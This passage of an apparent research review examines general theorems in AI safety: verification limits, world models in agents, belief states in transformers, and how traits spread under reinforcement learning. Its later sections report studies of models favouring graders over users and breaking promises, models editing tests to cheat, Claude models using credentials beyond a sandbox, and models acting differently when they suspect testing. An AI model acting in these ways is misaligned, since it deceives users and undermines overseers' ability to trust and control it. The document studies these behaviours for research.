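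A designer can use this result as they would Rice's theorem, by choosing a system simple enough to verify or by adding a filter. The theorem also concerns only very small error rates, below 2^−m for a policy with m input bits. A designer who can tolerate failures in 1 percent of cases can run about 300 random tests and, if none fails, be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system doesn't behave differently when tested.

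Designers can also use Yao's point about rare disasters. To have a 95 percent chance of observing a one-in-a-million event, a developer needs about three million independent examples. Developers therefore shouldn't wait for such examples to turn up. They can simulate the disaster or limit what the system can do. The arguments about storage and training are only sketches, and the paper gives no figure for how much information the safety rules contain.

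The second paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), goes further and argues that every useful universal approximator is full of catastrophic failures. A universal approximator is a type of system that, if large enough, can match any continuous function as closely as we like, and most neural network designs qualify.

For the most common networks, the paper counts as a catastrophe every boundary between regions where the network computes different linear functions. But only the slope of the output changes at these boundaries, and the output itself doesn't jump. Income tax brackets work the same way. Someone whose income crosses from the 20 percent bracket into the 40 percent bracket pays 40 pence on the next pound instead of 20, but their total bill doesn't jump.

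For the general case, Yao argues that a system able to approximate every function must be able to approximate catastrophic ones. That is true, but it doesn't show that a particular trained network approximates a catastrophic function. The paper also cites adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network fail. These are a real problem in many networks, but finding them in existing systems doesn't prove that every possible system must have them.

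A designer could do little with the paper's bound. In its worked example, a network with two inputs, the largest safe size is about 0.00003, where size means the number of neurons or parameters. Every network has at least one, so the bound excludes all of them, even one that always gives the same harmless answer. Like the claim that every design flatters, it can't help anyone choose between designs. Both papers leave developers to limit capability, accept the risk or find some new approach. Yao accepts that neural networks are useful in practice, partly because the failures are unlikely to occur on ordinary inputs. If so, a designer needs to know how often they occur and what causes them, and the theorem doesn't help with either.

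### Hardness proofs that depend on a conjecture

Some impossibility results have correct proofs but depend on a conjecture that may turn out to be false. Many proofs that a problem takes a very long time to solve are of this kind. For example, the 3-SAT problem is to determine whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition has three terms, such as "A or B or not C". Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

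In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and an internal Claude model found the core of it with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many theorems have the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, this problem needs exponential time". They remain valid, but they no longer give a reason to think the problem is hard. Some of these problems may still be hard, but researchers will need other arguments to show it.

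Yao's proof that verification is coNP-complete starts from the problem of whether a formula is true for every combination of inputs. It does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis does not affect it. If P ≠ NP, which remains unproven, coNP-completeness implies that no algorithm can do the verification in polynomial time (a fixed power of the input's length, such as n^3), but not that verification takes exponential time. Yao's broader statement that the time needed for verification grows exponentially with capability therefore needs further support, which the Exponential Time Hypothesis can no longer provide.

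Shannon's theorem and Rice's theorem don't depend on any conjecture about how fast computers can solve problems. Thornley's theorems have conditions, but these describe the agent, and a designer who wants a working off switch is trying to make one of those conditions false. Someone who relies on a hardness proof, by contrast, needs the conjecture behind it to be true.

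## General theorems that tell researchers where to look

Defenders of general claims argue that they rule out classes of design, and impossibility results support this. Defenders also argue that general claims help researchers decide what to look for inside a real system. Their best example is the theorem that certain capable agents must contain a world model, an estimate of how the environment responds to their actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem by showing how to extract the model from an agent's choices.

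### Goal depth and failure rate

The theorem describes an agent's competence with two numbers. The first, goal depth (n), is the number of steps the agent has to complete in the right order. "Go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2. If a goal can be met in different ways, such as by repairing a machine or fetching an engineer, its depth is that of the longest alternative.

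For every goal up to depth n, an agent with failure rate δ must have a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any policy could achieve. If the best possible robot would complete a task 80 percent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 must complete it at least 40 percent of the time.

Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and observe its choices can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

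√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives this limit for P = 0.5.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that does much worse than the best possible one must have an accurate model if its failure rate holds for long enough tasks. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event's probability P is 0.01, n is 101 and δ is 0, the error can be as large as 0.014. That is larger than P itself, so the agent may act as if the event never happens. This is a serious gap for safety because many of the accidents that designers worry about are rare.

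The theorem also requires the environment to have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes permanent damage, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot that can break a vase beyond repair.

### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70 percent of the time, and we want to learn this number by watching the robot. The robot succeeds if it flashes a green light, then pushes the door ten times, and the door opens at most k times. It also succeeds if it flashes a red light, then pushes ten times, and the door opens more than k times.

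The robot has to choose a light before it touches the door, so its first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. If k is 2, it should flash red, because the door will almost certainly open more than twice. If k is 9, it should flash green. An optimal robot switches from red to green when k reaches 7, because the door has a 35 percent chance of opening at most six times and a 62 percent chance of opening at most seven times. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from the switching point and divide by the number of pushes, here 10, to estimate the chance that a push opens the door as 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

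A less competent robot gives us a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the less likely alternative as long as that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, and our estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75.

The method doesn't require looking inside the robot, so it would work even if the robot's makers kept its parameters secret. The proof uses only a small family of either-or goals for each probability, so the robot doesn't have to be good at every goal up to depth n.

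### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error.

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
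|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals. The average error fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall was at most 4 percent. An agent that could handle goals four times as deep therefore had about half the error. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the worst-case failure rate 1. The theorem guarantees nothing at that rate.

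The result is encouraging for the method, but the agents in this experiment already had explicit world models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its own experience and used them to plan. The error left in the bottom row is roughly what we would expect from that limited experience. An agent that takes 10,000 steps tries each combination of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model the agent already has, but it provides no evidence that agents built without an explicit model learn one. The only support for that claim is the theorem, which has stricter conditions.

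### Agents that need no model

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that their result about world models doesn't extend to every agent. If it did, it would be no more informative than the claim that every design uses energy. The second theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach with their very next action. An observer can't put any limit on the transition probabilities by watching such an agent. Suppose both of a robot's actions are equally likely to open the door. Either choice is then optimal, whether the door opens 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. An agent with only immediate goals has to know which action is best, but not how likely each result is.

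Together, the theorems show that some agents must have a model and others need not. Researchers can therefore start their search with agents that succeed at long tasks. The theorems are less helpful to a designer who wants an agent to remain ignorant of its surroundings, because an agent that doesn't need a model may still learn one.

The older good regulator theorem has no such dividing line. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby actually proved that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. They then interpreted the policy as a model. But a deterministic policy can be constant. A heater that keeps a room most stable by always running at the same setting would count as a model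 of the room, although nobody could use it to predict anything.

The range of goals matters as much as their length. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent with an optimal policy for a single reward function over states. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, learning the agent's policy gives us N log2 M bits of information about the environment, where N is the number of states and M is the number of actions. This holds for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full description of such an environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities, and 46 bits are far too few to specify them even roughly. So we can't infer a detailed world model from perfect performance on one goal.

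### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem requires a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this condition for agents with a failure rate below one half. The proof can't go beyond one half because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the green and red lights can succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error can be up to 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent.

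Cifuentes also found simpler goals that are enough to recover a deterministic agent's model. We can ask the robot to choose between making the door open r times in a row and making it fail s times in a row. With our door, the best robot prefers three openings to one failure, because 0.7³ is 0.34 and the chance of a failure is 0.3. But it prefers one failure to four openings, because 0.7⁴ is 0.24. An observer who sees just these two choices can work out that the door opens between 68 and 72 percent of the time.

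The other part of the extension covers agents that can't observe the full state of their environment. Surprisingly, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because Cifuentes defines goals in terms of the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing, and sets no time limit. An agent can therefore do as well as possible by choosing a light and then moving at random until it has reached the door enough times. It needs to know how often the door opens to choose the light, but no other decision requires any knowledge.

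Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and might fail if delays make the outcome worse. Real tasks usually have both features. Nayebi's theorem, which allows for different hidden rules that produce the same observations, is therefore a better guide to a robot with poor sensors.

### Agents that are good at only some things

A harder problem for the original theorem is that small weaknesses add up over long tasks. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied deterministic agents that choose each action from the current state and goal alone. They proved that if such an agent is even slightly worse than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows.

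Suppose an agent is 99 percent as likely as the best agent to complete each step of a task. At a depth of 101, it succeeds about 36 percent as often as the best agent, so its failure rate is 0.64. At a depth of 500, its failure rate is over 0.99. For P = 0.5, the limit on the error rises from 0.12 at the first depth to 0.39 at the second. Deeper goals therefore eventually make the guarantee worse for this agent, although they were supposed to give a more accurate model.

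Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on those goals, its model of that transition must be accurate, even if the agent is bad at everything else. In a maze with 625 cells, the agent reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door when the researchers put them at transitions that had passed the test. It often got stuck going round in circles when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

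But the tester must already know the true transition probability or have a good estimate of it. A company could get an estimate from a simulator or from records of earlier use, but not for a situation nobody has encountered. Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone is a poor guide where an agent performs badly, because we can invent a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal.

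### Does the theorem favour model-based designs?

Some developers build model-free agents, which learn what to do without learning an explicit model of their environment. They do this partly because accurate models of the real world are very hard to learn. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended this approach in 1991 by proposing that the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues answer that a model-free agent that becomes general enough will have learned a model anyway, so its developers haven't avoided the difficulty. They conclude that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free agents and favours agents with explicit models.

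The theorem removes that motivation, but it doesn't favour explicit models. If every sufficiently general agent has a model, then having one is no reason to prefer either design. Developers might be happy to get the model as a by-product of model-free training, and the theorem doesn't show which approach needs less data or computing power. Richens and colleagues mention other advantages of explicit models, such as learning from less data and being easier to interpret. These may be good reasons to choose explicit models, but they are claims about particular kinds of system that developers have to test separately. The theorem also weakens the interpretability argument, because its proof contains a method for extracting a model from an agent that has no explicit one.

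That method would be hard to use in large environments. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An efficient search over 100 values of k takes about seven questions per combination, or 14,000 in total. An environment described by just 30 yes-or-no features, with the same five actions, has about a billion states and almost six billion billion combinations. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

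The choice between the two designs is also less clear than it sounds. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Some recent systems learn to predict actions and their consequences together. Their developers can't follow the advice to build a model-based agent without first deciding what counts as model-based.

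Richens and colleagues also hope that an extracted model could help people check an agent's plans, because the model should become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. This would be valuable when an agent understands its environment better than its supervisors do. But a model of the environment does not describe the agent's goals. For example, a robot that protects vases and a robot that smashes them both need to predict what happens when a vase falls.

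The theorem doesn't establish where in a network the model is, or whether the agent uses it. An agent could consist of an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation. We could recover the door's 70 percent from the agent's choices of light, although no entry in the table contains that number. Real networks are far too small to hold such a table, which is a reason to expect something more compact, but that reason isn't part of the proof. The paper was earlier titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain", the word in the current title, is closer to what the proof establishes.

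Even so, the theorem is useful to researchers who study the internals of neural networks. A network's choices depend on its internal activity, so if those choices contain information about the environment, that information must be somewhere inside the network. Researchers who fail to find a world model in a very capable agent therefore have reason to suspect their tools before concluding that the agent has none.

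### Selection theorems

Wentworth's search for selection theorems could lead to more results of this kind. Selection theorems concern the agents that training, evolution or market competition tends to produce.

Suppose, for example, that many gamblers bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, and each always stakes the same fraction of their money on heads at even odds. Those who stake everything have the highest average winnings but are almost certain to go broke. In the long run, the gamblers who stake 20 percent end up richest, with their money growing by about 2 percent per bet. Staking 20 percent also maximises the expected logarithm of a gambler's money. After thousands of bets, most of the money will therefore belong to people who behave as if they were maximising that quantity, even if none of them is trying to. The argument that competition removes incoherent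 agents has the same form.

Different kinds of selection can require different knowledge. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which records what causes what. Someone can predict rain from a barometer without knowing whether the barometer causes the rain, but if a child moves the needle by hand, the person making the prediction needs to know that it doesn't. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar environment. A developer who wants to know what an agent has learned should therefore ask which kinds of change its training included.

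The post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* considers a more ambitious question, whether a system that reliably brings about particular results far away must contain a world model and a process that searches for plans. A commenter objected that a black hole steers distant matter into a small range of states and contains neither. The reply was that one counterexample could be enough in principle, but might only show that the description of the problem was missing something. The missing part could be a premise that the system was selected for doing well on a variety of tasks, which would exclude the black hole. But the more such premises a theorem needs, the more a researcher has to know about how a real system was trained before applying the theorem to it.

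### Belief states in transformers

Work on language models tests more directly whether general theory can guide a search inside a network. The theory concerns prediction. Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and keeps repeating this pattern. We start reading at an unknown point, so each of the three positions is equally likely to come next. If we see a 0, there is a 2/3 chance that it was the fixed 0 and a 1/3 chance that it was the random digit. If we then see another 0, the first must have been random and the second fixed, so the next digit will be a 1.

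At each moment, our belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. Each corner means certainty about one position. As we read different sequences, the point moves around the triangle, and for some machines the points it can reach form a fractal. The theory of optimal prediction implies that a perfect predictor must keep track of these beliefs, whatever it is made of.

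It must do so even when two beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next digit. After reading "01" from the start, the next digit is random. After "10", it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance of a 0 is 50 percent in both cases, but in the first case we know the digit after that will be a 0. A predictor that treated the two cases as the same would do worse one step later.

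Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from machines like this one. They first calculated the pattern of beliefs, then looked for it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. For a machine with three hidden states, they searched the 64 dimensions of the final residual stream for a plane on which the network's activity matched the predicted points, and found one that clearly showed the fractal.

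A researcher searching through 64 dimensions might find almost any pattern by accident, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It was still visible when they chose the surface using 20 percent of the data and tested it on the other 80 percent. When they assigned the predicted beliefs to the wrong sequences, the pattern collapsed towards a single point.

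A second machine printed two random digits followed by a third that was 1 if the two differed and 0 if they matched. A reader of its output can have 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of beliefs inside the network. The theoretical distances between beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in these measurements, while differences in next-digit predictions accounted for only 31 percent. The network had therefore kept information about digits beyond the next one, although its training rewarded it only for predicting the next digit.

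In this second case, Shai and colleagues found the pattern only when they combined the activity of all the layers. It makes sense that the final layer alone didn't contain it, because just before a network produces its output, it can discard distinctions that don't affect the next digit. A researcher who had looked only at that layer would have wrongly concluded that the theory had failed.

The theory also doesn't imply that the pattern will lie on a flat surface. A hand-built transformer solves the second task perfectly without arranging its beliefs this way. Researchers discovered by experiment that trained transformers do arrange them this way, and others have found the same patterns in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time.

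### How attention changes the prediction

The general theory describes what a perfect predictor has to represent, but not how a transformer calculates it. The ideal method updates the previous belief after each digit. A transformer can't do this directly within one layer, because its attention mechanism gathers information from all earlier positions at once and adds up the results.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out what a predictor could do under this restriction (*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, 2025). It can start from the average belief and add a separate correction for each digit it has seen, ignoring how the digits interact. This produces a different fractal, which they found in one-layer transformers, in the activity just after attention. The next part of the layer then stretched and compressed it into the pattern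 the general theory predicts.

They could also predict how much attention the network would give to earlier digits. Their machines had three hidden states and moved to each of the other two with probability x at every step. The influence of a digit seen n steps ago should be proportional to (1 − 3x)^n. When x is 0.15, this factor is 0.55 after one step, 0.30 after two and 0.17 after three. The attention in the trained network closely matched this decline.

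If x is more than 1/3, the number in brackets is negative and the influence alternates between positive and negative. When x is 0.4, for example, the machine has only a 20 percent chance of staying in its current state, so evidence that it is in state A now is evidence against A at the next step. But the weights in an attention head, a single unit of the attention mechanism, can't be negative, so Piotrowski and colleagues predicted that one head would not be enough. Transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the pattern and made worse predictions. Transformers with two heads found the predicted solution, in which one head adds and the other subtracts.

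The specific advice for a builder is that a one-layer transformer needs at least two attention heads for data of this kind. Piotrowski and colleagues derived it from a general theory of prediction, a fact about the architecture (attention weights can't be negative) and a fact about the data (x is more than 1/3). None of these would have been enough alone. The theory of prediction also applies to recurrent networks, which have no attention heads, and the limit on attention weights causes no trouble when x is small.

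The predictions have so far succeeded only on a very small scale. The machines that Shai and colleagues used had between three and five hidden states. In the simple family that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, each hidden state had its own digit. The activity after attention closely matched the predicted fractal when a state printed its own digit between 20 and 60 percent of the time, but the match gradually worsened outside that range. A full set of beliefs about natural language would need more dimensions than a transformer's residual stream has, so a language model would have to compress them. To predict what the compressed version looks like, researchers would need to know which distinctions the model can lose without predicting much worse, and that depends on its training data and architecture.

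## Claims about training methods rather than about all systems

The prediction about attention heads depended on facts about transformers as well as a theory of prediction. Some researchers instead narrow their claims by specifying how a system learned, while leaving open what it is built from. Companies now usually train a language model on text and then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader (often a program that checks the answer) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL can also describe how a recurrent network is trained or how a dog learns to sit, so a claim about everything that learns this way might still hold if transformers are replaced.

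Turner's test for retargetability already varies training, by moving a robot's reward and checking whether a newly trained robot follows it. The newer work tries to calculate which behaviours will spread.

### How a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in RL make a trait more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, explains that this is useful because developers who know what made a bad trait spread can deal with the cause.

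A few weeks earlier, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, had derived an equation for this kind of change. Give every possible answer a trait score s, which might be 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a plain one. The trait level T is the average score of the model's answers. For each answer, let ω be its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then the change in the trait level is

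ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs],

where E is an average over the model's answers before the step, and Δs is any change in the score of the same answer. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability.

If the scores stay fixed, the new trait level is E[ωs], because each answer's new probability is its old one times ω. The old level was E[s]. The new probabilities add up to 1, so E[ω] = 1, and the difference E[ωs] − E[s] equals E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the covariance of ω and s.

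Suppose a grader rewards correct answers and ignores flattery, and one training step makes each correct answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong answer 0.8 times as likely.

| Kind of answer | Before | ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong and flattering | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong and plain | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

Flattery rises from 40 to 44 percent, although the grader did not score it. The equation gives the same increase of 4 percentage points: (0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) − 0.4 = 0.04. Flattery spreads because the model's correct answers were already flattering more often than its wrong ones. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. The second term in the equation is zero here, since a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model writes it. That term matters for traits that researchers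 measure inside a network, because training can change how the network represents them.

Biologists know this as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how a trait's average changes between generations. It doesn't distinguish a trait that earns reward from one that merely accompanies it. Soubki and colleagues use the long-tailed widowbird, whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long, as an example of hitchhiking, in which a trait merely accompanies fitness. But in the experiment they cite, males with extra feathers glued to their tails had more success in mating, so the long tail may well have increased mating success itself. A developer needs to settle the same question about flattery. If the grader rewards flattery, the developer should fix the grader. If flattery only happens to accompany correct answers, more examples of plain correct answers might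 be enough.

The derivation assumes only that a training step never makes an impossible answer possible. It has no premise about reward, so it applies equally to a model that learns by imitation. Like the claim that every design uses energy, the equation is true whatever the developer does, and it rules out nothing without a further fact about ω.

Soubki and colleagues measured ω directly. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. In most runs, each question included a suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They used 512 questions with wrong suggestions to measure how strongly the suggestions pulled the model towards them. The equation closely accounted for how this pull changed over 100 training updates. Calculating ω,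 though, required the model's probabilities after each update as well as before it, so the equation can explain a change that has already happened but can't forecast one on its own.

### Forecasting what will spread

A forecast needs a rule for how training sets ω. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has one for GRPO, a common form of RL in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and training reinforces those that beat the group's average. In each batch of training, a behaviour gains

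Δθ = κη × π × Ā.

Here π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how many standard deviations those attempts beat the group by on average, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The gain is in log-weight, so a gain of 0.02 multiplies the behaviour's weight by about 1.02.

If the constant is 0.1 and Ā is 1, a behaviour that appears in 20 percent of attempts gains about 2 percent per batch, while one that appears in 1 percent gains 0.1 percent. A common behaviour therefore grows faster than a rare one that receives the same reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this sort of effect "rich-get-richer dynamics" and uses it to argue for studying the model that enters RL as well as the rewards it receives there.

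Beam's developers compared predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs. How common a behaviour was before RL helped predict its gain, but some behaviours changed dramatically, and the forecasts improved when the developers added the behaviour's advantage under the reward. The forecasting rule doesn't refer to layers or attention heads, but it assumes a particular training method and includes a constant that has to be fitted.

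### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Their example is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that. The rule for GRPO helps explain why this could happen.

Suppose a model trains for 10,000 batches, divided equally among its environments. In each environment it can succeed by using a local skill, which it does in 50 percent of attempts, or by reasoning about the grader, which it does in 0.1 percent. Both work equally well. The table shows how much each gains from training, in arbitrary units (the number of batches times the fraction of attempts). For simplicity, the fractions stay at their starting values.

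| Environments | Batches in each | Gain of each local skill | Gain of reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

A local skill improves only in its own environment, while reasoning about the grader improves with every batch. The two gains are equal at 500 environments because the model starts out using the local skill 500 times as often as it reasons about the grader. If it reasoned about the grader ten times less often at the start, the gains would be equal at 5,000 environments.

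*Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model of this competition, found a similar relationship. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, it can dominate by the end of training in the model if there is enough variety. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when its initial frequency and the amount of variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

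The calculation assumes that reinforcing a strategy in one environment strengthens it in all the others. If a learner stored its behaviour for each environment in a separate table, success in one would not affect its behaviour in another, and training on varied environments would give reward-seeking no advantage. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, restates the toy model with the more realistic assumption that motives and skills carry over between tasks according to how similar the tasks are. But which tasks count as similar depends on how the network represents them, so the claim depends on architecture as well as training.

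Training across varied environments can favor general strategies other than reasoning about the grader. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Developers vary training partly to build general skills, so the prediction that variety favors reasoning about the grader is a poor reason to make training narrower. It is a better reason to check which general strategies training is reinforcing.

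Rewards also don't specify the order in which a network learns its strategies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that neural networks trained by RL with gradient descent begin with simple policies that fall far short of the best possible reward, then move to complex ones that come closer. The paper reports this pattern in a small grid world. If reward-seeking takes complicated reasoning, it might appear only late in training, even where it would have increased reward from the start.

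Before using these ideas to plan a training run, a developer would have to measure:

- how often the model shows the trait before RL begins;
- how much more reward it earns with the trait than without it, in each environment;
- how far reinforcement in one environment carries over to others;
- how quickly the model could learn a local skill for each task instead;
- the constant for the developer's own training recipe.

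Even the starting rate of reward-seeking is hard to measure, because a reward-seeking model and a model with the goal of helping behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

### Measuring reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models put their grader's preferences ahead of users' by changing what the models believed those preferences were. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies write code in the style their documents attributed to the grader, the model gives more weight to the grader's preferences than to users'.

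The two preferences must conflict. In early trials the documents covered only one party's taste, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model might then have written the grader's favourite code to please users.

The researchers checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They then applied the method to four stages of the RL run that produced OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other parties.

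They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one version, the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other they said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finished tasks | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
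|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested it only in that case would have concluded that RL had improved it. The difference between the early and late versions also appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

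This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader came to matter more during that run, but it comes from one run of one family of models, and mostly from short tasks. It also doesn't test the prediction about variety, which would require at least two runs with equal computing power and different numbers of environments. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) makes comparisons of this general kind on smaller agents, with over 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments.

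Models can also respond very differently to the same kind of training. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The shift grew in both models, but nobody could have worked out by how much from the training method alone.

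In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, but didn't find the effect. The method may have failed rather than the prediction, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before they got reliable results. Even so, "RL produces reward-seekers" is too broad a claim to rely on. Someone could now compare the two models' training histories for differences in length, variety or how often the models reasoned about graders at the start.

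### Why one model misbehaves more than another

Three Claude models from Anthropic are an even clearer example of why premises should be specific. In November 2026 the company reported tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain a model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, and the older Mythos 5 in 39 percent.

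No claim that is true of all three models can explain why one model's rate of leaving the sandbox is about twelve times the others'. Arguments that capable agents tend to seek power apply to all three if they apply to any, and all three are Claude models. Hempel and Oppenheim's scheme explains an event by laws plus conditions, so an explanation here needs a condition that differs between the models and a law that connects it with leaving the sandbox. The condition might be a reward, a set of training tasks or a stage of alignment training, and Anthropic is much better placed than outsiders to find out which.

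Defenders of general claims can fairly reply that arguments about power-seeking are a reason to run such a test. But Anthropic can't learn from those arguments what it did right between one model and the next.

The difference might also be partly due to whether the models thought they were being tested. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. After the results for o3, we should take this possibility seriously. A model that stays in the sandbox because it expects a grader to check might leave if it thinks nobody will.

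Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared kinds of training in experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

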